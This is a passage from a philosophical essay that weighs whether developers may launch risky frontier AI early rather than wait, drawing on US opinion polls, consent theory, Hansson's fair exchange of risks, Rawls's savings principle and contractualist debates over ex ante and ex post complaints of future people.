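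*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe, and 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, is a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. Its president, Max Tegmark, then claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). His 95% includes people who were unsure and people happy to leave the matter to normal business.

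Polls from autumn 2026 mostly asked about AI in general. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said it was too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. In another poll, reported in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

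One of the autumn polls, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, did ask about human extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to it, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saying so. Half of all respondents also said that AI was good for them personally, so many people seem to like the products while worrying about where the technology is going.

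These polls covered only Americans, who make up about 4% of the people at risk, and an answer to a pollster is not informed consent. But the polls are evidence against any developer's claim that the public has accepted the risk.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control of it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025. The statement's website lists 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and two Americans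 from opposite political camps, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

The signatories demand both conditions, which rules out a launch that is popular but dangerous or safe but unwanted. Hardin quotes Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, who said that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". Aguirre said the institute had asked, though it had asked only 2,000 Americans. Stuart Russell, another signatory and a leading AI researcher, denied that the proposal was a ban in the usual sense and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

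The requirement for public support protects people alive today, since only they can give or withhold it. Future people depend more on the safety requirement, because a safe system benefits them even without their consent.

### Why the living cannot consent for everyone else

Even if opinion reversed and 90% of the world's adults voted to launch now, they could not waive the claims of the other 10%, of children, or of people born later, because only the person a claim protects can waive it. Supporters also cannot accept the risk only for themselves. A volunteer in a drug trial risks his own body, but permanent catastrophe is a dependent risk, so someone who votes for a 20% risk votes to impose it on everyone.

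Democracies impose risks on people who voted against them. Governments build nuclear plants, raise speed limits and go to war over the objections of large minorities. They also leave debts and treaties to people not yet born. But the losing side had a vote and may win the next one, and later generations can repeal a law or renegotiate a treaty. Neither group could reverse a permanent catastrophe. Even with debts, governments argue that the borrowing was fair to later taxpayers or paid for things they would use, not that those taxpayers agreed to it.

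A vote can decide which of several acceptable policies a country adopts, but it cannot make an unacceptable risk acceptable. But if most living people vote against the launch because they refuse to accept the risk, their own claims are a serious objection, whatever future people would have wanted.

### Guessing what future people would agree to

Perhaps someone can work out whether future people would consent. Doctors do something similar when they assume that an unconscious woman in an emergency ward would want them to save her life. Philosophers in the contract tradition use hypothetical consent more widely. They ask what everyone would agree to in an ideal situation, such as John Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles without knowing their place in society.

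Gunderson thinks this fails for future people. The doctors can rely on what most people around them want, but nobody knows what people will value several generations from now, or how new technologies will affect their values. He cites Jürgen Habermas, who observed that even a better memory could be a curse for someone with things to forget. *Risk Ethics* also argues that appealing to ideal situations has not made judgements about risk easier or less controversial. Cautious people in the original position might refuse a 20% transition risk, while others might accept it for the chance of a much better world.

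Nobody knows whether a woman born in 2090 would want to live for three hundred years. We can much more safely predict that she would not want to live in a permanently collapsed society, and that she would not accept twice the risk of one unless she also stood to gain from taking that risk.

Even if we were certain that someone would consent, that would not be the same as having their consent. A man might have sold his car to his neighbour for £5,000 yesterday, but the neighbour still can't drive it away today and leave the money on the doorstep. Doctors may act on presumed consent because the patient could die before she can answer. A seventy-five-year-old who could die before a delayed AI launch is in a similar emergency, but most of the people at risk are not. Waiting ten years would not allow anyone to ask a woman born in 2090, but a child who is six now would be sixteen and could speak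 for herself.

### Someone to decide on their behalf

Parents make medical decisions for infants, and relatives often do so for patients who have lost the ability to decide. Gunderson, drawing on the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, writes that one person can substitute their judgement for another's only if they know what that person wanted. This can work for a grandmother with dementia who often talked about how she wanted to die. But if someone has never held any values, a representative can only act in that person's best interests, and consent is no longer involved.

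A duty to protect someone's best interests limits the risks a representative may accept. A father may agree to heart surgery that has a 20% chance of killing his infant daughter if she will die without it. He must not agree to the same operation so that surgeons can practise, or because the hospital has offered to pay him. A representative of future people could likewise accept the early launch only if it was good for future people themselves, which is disputed.

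The representative would also need to be impartial, and impartial candidates are hard to find. The seventy-five-year-old and the company's shareholders would all gain from an early launch. When Bryson Gillette asked Americans who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organisations came first and technology companies fourth. Scientists could estimate the danger better than most people, but that would not entitle them to waive anyone's claims. A commissioner for future generations, like the one in Wales, could argue for future people but could not waive their claims either.

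The best-interests standard is also hard to apply to extinction, because there would be no future people for a representative to speak for. A representative could object to collapse or loss of control on behalf of the people who would live through it, but an objection to extinction would have to rest on the interests of people already alive or on some reason other than future people's interests.

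Gunderson's own proposal avoids guessing at people's values. He thinks respect for moral agency, the ability to reason about right and wrong and act accordingly, requires earlier people to leave later people able to exercise it. A future in which AI systems manipulated what everyone believed would fail this test. But a future might pass even if people had no power over how AI systems ran the world, so long as they could still think for themselves and treat each other decently. The test is therefore too weak to be a complete account of what earlier people owe later ones.

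### Does the argument condemn having children?

Every child will suffer illness and grief and eventually die, and no child agreed to this. If it is always wrong to expose future people to serious harm without their consent, it seems wrong to have children.

Shiffrin (1999), in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, thinks it can be permissible to injure someone who cannot be asked in order to save him from a worse injury, as when a rescuer breaks an unconscious man's arm while pulling him from a wreck. She thinks it is much harder to justify injuring him only to make him better off. In her best-known example, a rich man wants to share his fortune with people on an island he cannot reach, so he drops gold bars from a plane, and one breaks an islander's arm. The islander ends up much richer, but the rich man still seems to have wronged him. Having children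 also imposes both harms and benefits without consent, and it looks more like dropping the gold than like the rescue, because parents do not save a child from anything by conceiving her.

Others have used Shiffrin's argument to conclude that having children is always wrong, though Shiffrin does not. D'Alessandro sets out the reasoning in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. It holds that nobody may impose serious harm on others without their consent, that parents do this to their children, and that a couple who stay childless wrong nobody, because people who are never born have no rights. D'Alessandro worries that a powerful AI built to follow such principles might favour human extinction. Anyone who opposes dangerous AI on grounds of consent alone faces the same problem, because the surest way to avoid imposing risks on future people is to prevent them from ever existing.

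A strict ban on exposing anyone to serious harm without consent therefore cannot be right, unless having children is wrong too. Under the more modest principle used so far, exposing people to serious risk without their consent only needs some other justification. Parents usually have one. They act partly for the child's good, hoping to give her a life she will be glad to have, and most children do grow up to be glad of their lives. Parents also care for the child for years and stay to deal with whatever goes wrong. One can object that people mostly have children for their own sake, and that no child was waiting to be helped, but parents who wanted company in old age can still raise a child well.

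Many developers also say that they hope to benefit future people, and some probably mean it. But they will not raise the woman born in 2090, and nobody will be able to call on them if her world has collapsed. Parents take this risk mainly with their own child, while a developer takes it with everyone's children, including those whose parents campaigned against the launch.

Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) argue in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* that a child can rarely show that existence itself harmed her. They still defend a principle of parental responsibility, which says that it is wrong to have children under extremely adverse conditions. Suppose a doctor tells a woman that any child she conceives this month will probably have a painful lifelong disease, and that the danger will be gone in three months. Most people would think she should wait, even though a child conceived later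 would be a different child. An AI developer who can halve the risk by waiting is in a similar position. The woman would have a better excuse for not waiting if she were forty-four and this might be her last chance. Similarly, the developer can point to the people who would die during the delay.

D'Alessandro also describes a broader argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. Even a bus ride can slightly change when people meet and conceive, and so change who is born. The passenger then helps to cause every harm in those people's lives, so a strict rule against causing harm seems to require her to do as little as possible. D'Alessandro prefers Charlotte Unruh's reply that when an act does not raise anyone's risk beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The bus ride may change who is alive in 2090 without making their world any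 more dangerous. But an early launch would double the chance that whoever is born in 2090 will grow up in a permanently ruined world, if the catastrophe is one that people survive.

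## Can risks be exchanged fairly with people who cannot reciprocate?

Few people ever agreed to the dangers of road traffic, but most people don't think a careful driver wrongs them. One explanation is that traffic also benefits the people it endangers. Sven Ove Hansson based his fair exchange of risks on this idea. In his final version, a person's right against risk gives way only if the exposure belongs to a wider practice of taking risks that treats her fairly and leaves her better off. This does not require her consent, so the rule might justify imposing risks on people whom nobody can ask.

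### How Hansson reaches his rule

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts with the principle behind ordinary risk analysis, that a risk is acceptable if the benefit outweighs it. The problem is that the benefit can go to people other than those who bear the risk. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, describes a polluting factory whose economic value to Sweden as a whole exceeds the damage it does to people's health. The neighbours breathe all the pollution but get only a small share of the money.

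Hansson then tries the opposite extreme, under which nobody may expose a person to a risk unless that person gains more than she risks. This protects the factory's neighbours, but it also rules out traffic, because a stranger driving through Stockholm endangers Hansson and does him no good.

Hansson solves that problem with reciprocity. He allows a risk if several people bear the same one under a system in which each of them gains more than they lose. The stranger may endanger Hansson by driving because Hansson may drive too, and both are better off than if neither could. But this rule only covers exchanges of the same risk. In an example adapted from his, Anna lives beside a paint factory and never buys paint, while Bo lives beside a battery factory and never buys batteries. If Anna uses the batteries and Bo uses the paint, each bears a risk for the other's benefit, although the risks come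 from different chemicals. Hansson therefore widens the rule to cover any social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

The wider rule is too lenient. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and the other lives in safety. The rule permits this system because it works to the workers' advantage, leaving them slightly better off than they would be outside society. To exclude such cases, he adds that the system must be equitable, meaning that the person exposed gets a fair share of the advantages.

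Hansson calls the result a preliminary proposal and leaves open how large a fair share is. But under his rule, someone who imposes a risk must show that there is a good reason for Ms Smith in particular to bear it, whereas in ordinary risk analysis it is enough to show that the risk is worth taking overall.

### Why road traffic passes the test

Drivers must hold licences and insurance, obey speed limits and have their brakes inspected, so a careful driver takes part in a regulated system rather than simply endangering people. The system also benefits nearly everyone. Even people who never drive eat food delivered by lorry and may one day need an ambulance.

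The advantage is dependable because traffic accidents are numerous and mostly independent. In Hansson's example, compulsory seat belts would cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300. With so many accidents, chance evens out, and the belts actually save about a hundred people a year. For the same reason, most people can count on decades of travel without a serious injury. Hansson notes that chance does not even out in this way for a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life, and the same is true of a permanent catastrophe caused by AI.

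Equity is harder to achieve. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of John Oberdiek's work on risk points out that some people are pedestrians but never drivers, which makes them more vulnerable. A town can make traffic fairer to them with pavements, crossings and lower speed limits. Hansson's later work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, allows a further requirement that the system remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. Under that requirement, a blind man who will never drive might have a claim to cheap taxis.

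The speeding driver could say that he too belongs to a system that benefits the child he nearly hit. Hansson's rule needs a further condition to answer him. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) quotes a suitable one from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. The child can reasonably reject the risk from speeding, because traffic would benefit them just as much if everyone kept to the speed limit.

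### Applying the rule to frontier AI

A shopkeeper in Lagos doesn't expose the executives of OpenAI to any chance of extinction, so there is no exchange of like for like even among people now alive. She has gained vaccines, electricity and a telephone from risky technologies that other people developed, but she can keep these without the AI launch. A developer who cites them to justify the launch is repeating the speeding driver's argument. In the invented choice, waiting ten years offers everyone who lives long enough a similar benefit at half the risk. The seventy-five-year-old probably won't live that long, so his objection to waiting remains.

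The table sets out the exchange. "Time" marks what nobody could change, and "choice" marks what living people could change if they wanted to.

| Group | Risk they impose on the others | Risk they receive in return | Benefit | Say in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and investors | Transition risk | Nothing comparable | Profit, status and whatever good AI brings | Large |
| Other living people | Nothing comparable | Transition risk | Useful products now, perhaps cures later | Small (choice) |
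| People born in 2090 | None (time) | Transition risk | Uncertain, and partly up to the living (choice) | No vote (time); few representatives (choice) |

Generations overlap, so some future people will be able to endanger people alive today. Someone born in 2030 will be old enough to drive in the late 2040s and could run over a person who is forty today. But someone born in 2090 will never be able to endanger anyone who makes decisions about AI now.

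Some gaps in the table are better left unfilled. Giving the shopkeeper a machine with a 20% chance of killing everyone at OpenAI would not make the launch fairer. People accept mutual risks on the road because they want to travel, and the risks are a side effect that they try to reduce.

Because of the non-identity problem, Hansson's rule also needs a standard of comparison. Compared with never existing, almost any life worth living counts as an advantage, even a life in ruins. The standard therefore has to be what earlier people owed to whoever came next. This still leaves out people who never exist because of extinction, so only those alive when it happens have a claim under the rule.

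### Repaying one generation by helping another

People can also exchange benefits without directly helping those who helped them. In most state pension schemes, today's workers pay for today's pensioners and expect later workers to pay for them. The philosopher Axel Gosseries has examined this kind of indirect reciprocity and the reverse, in which each generation owes something to its successors because it received something from its predecessors. People alive now inherited sewers, courts, libraries and antibiotics from people they can never benefit in return, but they can meet their obligation by passing on at least as much.

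A developer might argue that risks belong in this exchange too. Earlier generations experimented with steam boilers and chemical plants, some of which poisoned land for decades, and people today are glad of the industry that followed. So perhaps each generation may take risks with later ones, just as earlier generations took risks with it.

The analogy with boilers fails because of the size of the stake. Exploding boilers killed thousands of people, but the next generation could still build safer ones. A permanent catastrophe would destroy most of what future people stand to inherit. Good odds of avoiding it don't settle what we owe them, just as someone who gambles the money he owes doesn't repay his debt by having an 80% chance of winning.

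The theory of indirect reciprocity has weaknesses. If a man's neighbour mows his lawn without being asked, it is hard to see why the man should then have to mow someone else's. Inheritance also cannot be the only source of duties to later people. A mother born in a ruined city, who inherited almost nothing, would still be wrong to poison her children's well.

Indirect reciprocity can't help the victims of a permanent catastrophe either. Suppose a man pays into a pension scheme for forty years, and it closes for good the day before he retires. He gets nothing, although his parents' generation drew their pensions. People born after a permanent collapse would be in a similar position. The generation that owed them a working world would be dead, and nobody later could compensate them.

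### A duty to save

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls observed that living people can do something for posterity but posterity can do nothing for them. He thought this was a fact of nature, neither just nor unjust, and that justice depends on how institutions respond to it. He proposed a savings principle. In the original position, people don't know which generation they belong to, so they would want each generation to set aside a fair amount for the next. The savings include knowledge, culture and just institutions as well as machines and buildings. Once just institutions are secure, a generation only has to maintain them.

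This principle doesn't depend on reciprocity, because the earliest generations save and receive nothing back. Applied to AI, it favours caution. It gives living people a duty to pass on working institutions, which a collapse or a loss of control would destroy. Because it doesn't require them to make the people of 2090 enormously rich, a developer cannot use it to argue that anyone owes those people the launch.

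Rawls's principle deals with how much a generation should save, and it doesn't settle how large a chance of losing everything a generation may take. But if humanity has a long future ahead, both cautious people and gamblers would probably reject the early launch if they didn't know when they would live. Its main benefit is that people get the technology ten years sooner, and they would be unlikely to live in those ten years.

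Savings might also serve as a remedy. Governments could fill grain stores, bury seed banks and print manuals for making antibiotics, so that survivors could rebuild. This would be worth doing because it can make permanent catastrophe less likely. But a catastrophe is permanent only if survivors fail to rebuild, so the people who live through one are by definition those the savings failed to rescue. After a loss of control to AI, even if the stores survived, whatever had taken control could decide who used them.

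### Paying in advance

Victims of ordinary accidents often receive money. On the standard definition, which is Nozick's, full compensation leaves a person no worse off than she would have been if the act had never happened. By that standard, the developer would owe nothing to a woman whose life is worth living and who would not exist if the AI system had not been launched. A fund for future people would instead have to aim to bring them to the condition they were owed.

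Endörfer examines whether contractualism can explain why victims should be compensated. Ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt, while ex post contractualists consider the harm that someone will foreseeably suffer, even if nobody can yet identify the victim.

Endörfer develops a case from Rahul Kumar about Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people are in Jeb's position, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by debris from a plane, so about ten of them can expect to be hit. Jeb is hit and loses an arm. If $500,000 would fully make up for such an injury, a government could pay that sum to each victim, or it could pay everyone under the flight paths fifty cents in advance, with no compensation later. Before the accident, both schemes have an expected value of fifty cents to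 Jeb. If the advance payment rises to a dollar, an ex ante contractualist has to say that nobody could reasonably reject that scheme. Yet it would be callous to refuse Jeb compensation after he loses his arm because he had already received a dollar.

Combining the two schemes doesn't help, because the government could always offer a slightly larger advance payment in place of the promise to victims. People who are anxious or dislike gambling might want more than a dollar, but Endörfer replies that they too would accept a large enough payment.

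A more promising defence is that people have a general duty to help the injured, whatever they were paid beforehand. Endörfer thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the help is worth as much as $500,000, ex post contractualists can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage, that it forbids fewer ordinary activities. If the help covers only medical care, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. Endörfer's argument is convincing if Jeb was paid a dollar, but weaker if he freely took $10,000 to give up his claim, because then he made a bargain that turned out badly.

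Future people cannot bargain over the risks we impose on them. Nobody today can pay someone living in 2090, and that person cannot sign away their claim. The most a company could do is set up a fund. If it invested $1 trillion now and the fund grew by 3% a year above inflation, the fund would hold about $6.6 trillion by 2090, or $660 each for ten billion people. If the AI launch went well, they could collect the money without having suffered any harm. If it caused a collapse, there might be no banks to pay them and nothing to buy, so the fund, unlike insurance, could be worthless when people needed it.

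Endörfer thinks ex post contractualists can accept a risky practice if its victims receive enough compensation. But he would usually forbid a practice that is nearly certain to cause someone a harm money cannot make up for, such as death, if nobody would suffer a comparable harm without it. He has in mind routine activities that expose so many people that some are almost certain to be harmed. His argument for prohibition therefore doesn't directly apply to an AI launch with an 80% chance of harming nobody. The developer cannot use his argument for permission either, because it depends on compensating the victims.

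Even full compensation does not always justify imposing a risk. Endörfer imagines someone who points a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger and pays for the treatment. This is plainly wrong however much the shooter pays, because the shooter has no right to use other people's bodies in this way.

### Is reciprocity or advantage missing?

A six-month-old baby endangers nobody on the road, and some people with severe disabilities never will. Traffic can still be fair to them, because they too need the food, doctors and visitors it brings. Hansson's final rule doesn't require the person exposed to impose any risk in return. He introduced reciprocity to explain how a stranger's driving could be to someone's advantage, but other benefits can also make a risk advantageous to the person exposed. If reciprocity were essential, it would be wrong to build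 a sound dam that protected a valley for two hundred years, because the people living below it in its second century could never endanger the builders.

Reciprocity also protects people by giving those who share a risk reasons to reduce it. Drivers on the same roads all have reasons to want good brakes and sober drivers. Future people can't pressure the living to be careful. Developers would die in an extinction too, which gives them some reason for care, but a collapse that began after their deaths would not harm them. Anyone who claims that a risk is good for future people should therefore have to offer better evidence than a driver would need to justify a risk to other drivers.

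The baby is also better off than the victims of a permanent catastrophe would be. If a car hits her, hospitals can still treat her, courts can hear her case and her parents can look after her. A permanent catastrophe would take away the system that was supposed to make the risk worthwhile, so its victims would get neither the benefits nor any remedy.

Before the outcome of a launch is known, future people might still have good prospects overall, depending on how much they stand to gain from advanced AI. But launching now rather than in 2036 would do little for the woman of 2090. Both dates are at least half a century before her birth, and she would probably have much the same medicines and machines either way. If the catastrophe is one that people survive, she would bear twice the risk of a ruined world in return for any remaining benefit of a ten-year head start. That benefit is too small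 to satisfy Hansson's rule. The later launch could satisfy it only if advanced AI improved her life enough to outweigh the remaining 10% risk and she received a fair share of the improvement.

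## How strong is a future person's complaint against the risk?

The woman born in 2090 has a complaint against an early launch. A man whose cancer will kill him within ten years has a complaint against the pause, because the AI system might have found a cure in time. If each person's loss counts separately, the developer has to work out whose complaint is stronger instead of adding up the people on each side.

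### Scanlon's test

Under the contractualism Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), whether a person can reasonably reject a principle depends on the alternatives. She can reasonably reject one that burdens her heavily if some alternative would burden nobody as much. The burden alone isn't enough, because every alternative might burden someone else far more.

Scanlon counts only personal reasons for objecting. A villager can object to a dam because it would flood her house, but not because it would lower total happiness in the country. Her reasons must also be ones that anyone in her position would have, such as wanting a home. This makes it easier to consider future people's objections, because a developer who knows nothing else about a woman living in 2090 can still be confident that she will want food and safety.

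Contractualists then compare complaints in pairs. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells Scanlon's example of Jones, who is suffering extremely painful electric shocks after an accident in a television station's transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes and upset millions of viewers. Each viewer's annoyance is trivial compared with Jones's pain, so the rescuer should cut the broadcast however many people are watching. The number of people matters only when their complaints are equally strong. Someone who can save either one person or two from death should save the two, because otherwise the second person's presence would make no difference to the choice.

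Under pairwise comparison, a contractualist also cannot appeal to the enormous number of future people, because they must compare one future person's complaint with one patient's.

### Before or after the outcome

Unlike Jones's rescuer, an AI developer doesn't know what will happen, and contractualists disagree about how to measure a complaint against a chance of harm. The ex ante view measures the complaint by each person's prospects, as in the case of Jeb, the farmer under the flight path. On this view, a 1% chance of losing a leg supports about a hundredth of the complaint that certainly losing it would. The ex post view measures the complaint by the harm that someone ends up suffering. Scanlon first held the ex post view and later adopted the ex ante view.

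Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, tests the two views on a choice between vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless a government vaccinates them, and it can produce only one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one leg paralysed for life. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of being completely healthy, but if it fails, the child dies. The children's chances are independent, so about 1,000 will die.

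An ex ante contractualist would choose Vaccine 2, because a 1-in-1,000 chance of death is a smaller burden for each child than the certainty of losing the use of a leg. An ex post contractualist would choose Vaccine 1, because each child who would die under Vaccine 2 has a stronger complaint than any child who would be paralysed under Vaccine 1. A million children would then lose the use of a leg.

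Frick thinks Vaccine 2 is clearly right, and he starts his defence with one child. If Clara were the only patient, Vaccine 2 would be the sensible choice, and if she died she would have no fair complaint about it. No child's treatment makes another child worse off, so it's hard to see how adding more children in the same position, even a million, could make the choice wrong. Ex post contractualists answer that among a million children somebody is certain to die. Frick replies that this "somebody" is a different child in each possible outcome. The certainty comes from adding up small chances that belong to different children, and contractualists are supposed to avoid that kind of adding.

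Steuwer adds a case in which polluted groundwater will make every Californian lose a little finger. An experimental chemical would prevent this but carries a one-in-forty-million risk of death for each person. Somebody in the state would probably die, so an ex post contractualist would forbid the state government to use it. In Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 people, the chance of any death is about 1%. The same view would therefore let that county, and every other small county, use the chemical, even though each resident faces the same risk either way.

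The ex ante view also has awkward results. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau imagines a hundred labourers about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. A woman with a detector could remove it, but she would catch pneumonia in the bad weather. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as the pneumonia would be for her. Since each labourer has only a 1% chance of being the victim, his ex ante complaint is a tenth as strong as hers. On this view, she may leave the mine in the field even though one of the labourers will step on it.

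The view also seems to permit seizing a few people at random for painful medical experiments, since nearly everyone's prospects would improve. Frick answers that every step of a scheme must be justifiable to each person at the time, and nobody could justify the experiment to the person undergoing it. A harder case for him is Gareth, a trapped miner whose rescue would use money that could instead cut every other miner's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. If there are a hundred other miners, the safety work would save about two lives, and Frick would rescue Gareth. If there are a million, it would save about 20,000, yet Gareth's complaint is still far stronger than any other miner's. Frick concludes that we can owe Gareth the rescue and still be right to spend the money on safety, because what we owe to individuals isn't all that matters morally. This is a large concession, because it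 also allows an appeal to the number of future people.

Steuwer keeps the ex ante view but measures prospects by objective chances, which exist in the world and don't merely reflect people's ignorance. Suppose Vaccine 2 fails only in children with a certain gene. Nobody knows which children have it, but they would be certain to die if Vaccine 2 were chosen, so Steuwer gives their complaint its full weight. If the vaccine instead fails at random, the complaint of the children who die shrinks to one against a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. This also explains the minefield case, if each labourer already has his own strip to till. The drawback is that a biological detail can decide whether a government may use a vaccine, even if the same number of children die. Steuwer accepts this, comparing it to a lottery, whose losers have less to complain about if they really could have won.

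Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, starts from the ex post view and adds a complaint about the risk itself. Someone shot in Russian roulette can complain about both the wound and the danger, while a player who isn't shot can complain only about the danger. Similarly, a child who dies because Vaccine 2 fails can complain about the death and the 1-in-1,000 risk of it. A child who gets Vaccine 1 can complain about a paralysed leg and the certainty of that injury, and Suikkanen thinks this child's combined complaint can be stronger. That seems to count the paralysis twice. He also points out that contractualists can adjust the weight given to risk so that his theory fits whatever verdict turns out to be right. He considers this a strength, but it means that a developer couldn't use the theory to find the right verdict.

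A future person's complaint is equally strong on the ex ante and ex post views. Steuwer imagines a gas with a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic and killing everybody in California. This is a dependent risk, because either all Californians die or none do. They all have the same prospects, so it makes no difference whether contractualists look at people's prospects or at the eventual victim. Permanent catastrophe is also a dependent risk. In the choice between a 20% risk now and a 10% risk in ten years, the woman's complaint on both views is a ten-percentage-point increase in her chance of a ruined life.

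### A hundred million small complaints

If the increase in risk were tiny, a future person's complaint would be tiny too. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, uses this point to argue against longtermism, the view that in many choices we ought to do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the far future. Curran grants that future people have the same sorts of complaint as living people, and assumes the size of the future population stays fixed.

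In her example, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would remove that risk. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment is 99.999% certain to cure him. The available money will pay for either the pills or Arthur's treatment. The pills would save 5,000 lives on average.

Ex ante, Arthur's complaint is about 20,000 times as strong as anyone else's, so he gets the money. Ex post, the group gets it if the risks are independent. Without the pills, close to 5,000 people will almost certainly die, each with a complaint as strong as Arthur's, and contractualists can save the larger number when complaints are equal.

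Curran then makes the risk dependent, so that either all 100 million people develop the disease or none do. The average is still 5,000 deaths, but no possible outcome has 5,000 deaths. There are 100 million complaints of death, each discounted by 99.995%, so Arthur has the strongest complaint ex post as well. Curran thinks that asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and rogue AI all have this structure. In *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2022), Marina Moreno also argues that longtermism loses its support if nobody may add up different people's interests. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* concludes that a contractualist donor should buy malaria nets before funding work on extinction risks.

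Curran admits that her argument seems to count against ordinary disaster protection too. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city, and the money that would protect them could instead cure a man called Donald. Her argument implies that the money should go to Donald, though most people expect a government to deal with the volcano. She replies that a long programme of disaster work will very probably save somebody eventually, even if no single project is likely to. She concedes that this doesn't cover a programme with only a 70% chance of saving lives, which still seems worth having. She also replies that evacuation plans work reliably when a volcano erupts. They seldom save anyone only because eruptions are rare, and a plan is more likely to save someone the longer a city keeps it. Efforts to protect the far future, by contrast, have a small chance of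 success because people now have so little control over it.

That reason applies much less to an AI launch, because a developer has a good deal of control over its system. In the invented choice, the pause removes ten percentage points of risk, 2,000 times the 0.005 points in Arthur's case. Curran allows that ex post contractualists can favour protecting future people when doing so changes the odds significantly.

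Her calculation depends on how much a pause would reduce the danger, which a high estimate of the danger doesn't settle. In 2020 Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century at about 1 in 10. If ten years of safety work only cut the risk of a launch from 20% to 19.9%, each future person's risk would fall by a tenth of a percentage point, and the cancer patient's complaint would be hundreds of times stronger. If another company launched anyway, both complaints against a single firm would be weaker. The firm's pause would do little for the woman of 2090, but it would also do the patient little harm, because the rival's system might cure him.

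Curran's case is also about aid. Whoever pays for the pills or for Arthur's treatment didn't give anyone the disease, whereas an AI developer creates the danger. Suppose curing Arthur meant releasing a chemical with a 0.005% chance of killing 100 million people. Many people who would have treated Arthur rather than provide the pills would hesitate to release it, though the weight that hesitation deserves depends on how much the difference between doing and allowing harm matters morally.

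### Wronging people who turn out to be fine

In *Risking Future Generations*, Kumar (2018) argues that a community can wrong later people by choosing a risky energy policy, even if no radiation ever escapes. Like Frick, he measures complaints ex ante, by what people could reasonably know when they chose. Suppose a couple ignore a doctor's advice to take a drug for six months before conceiving, and their child is born healthy. Kumar argues that they still put the child at risk, because the risk depended on their evidence about any child they might have, whatever genes this one turned out to carry. An AI developer likewise imposes risk on whoever lives in 2090, so Kumar thinks the non-identity problem doesn't remove the complaint. Parfit suggested that someone in this position might waive it because she is glad to be alive. Kumar replies that she can be glad of her life and still blame people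 who gave too little thought to the interests of anyone who would live then.

Curran and Kumar can both be right, because the woman can have a complaint however the launch turns out, and that complaint can still be weaker than someone else's. Kumar's community is easy to condemn because it gains so little. A company that launched early to please its shareholders would be in much the same position. But an early launch could save the cancer patient's life, and Kumar's argument doesn't settle how the woman's complaint compares with his.

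### The patient and the woman born in 2090

Suppose, for now, that people would survive any catastrophe, and that the woman will have a good life unless one happens. The pause raises her chance of a good life from 80% to 90%. Suppose also that the patient will certainly die within ten years without advanced AI, and that if the launch goes well he has a 50% chance of a cure in time. Launching now gives him a 40% chance of survival (half of 80%), and pausing gives him none. Pausing therefore lowers his chance of survival by 40 percentage points, while launching lowers her chance of a good life by 10. If his death would be as bad for him as a ruined life would be for her, his complaint is four times as strong, and pairwise comparison favours launching.

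The ex post view makes the comparison worse for her. Millions of patients would be in his position, and a launch that went well would almost certainly cure some of them, so there is about an 80% chance that someone would die because of the pause whom an early launch would have saved. Her complaint stays at ten percentage points because the outcome would be the same for all future people, so the ratio becomes eight to one against her.

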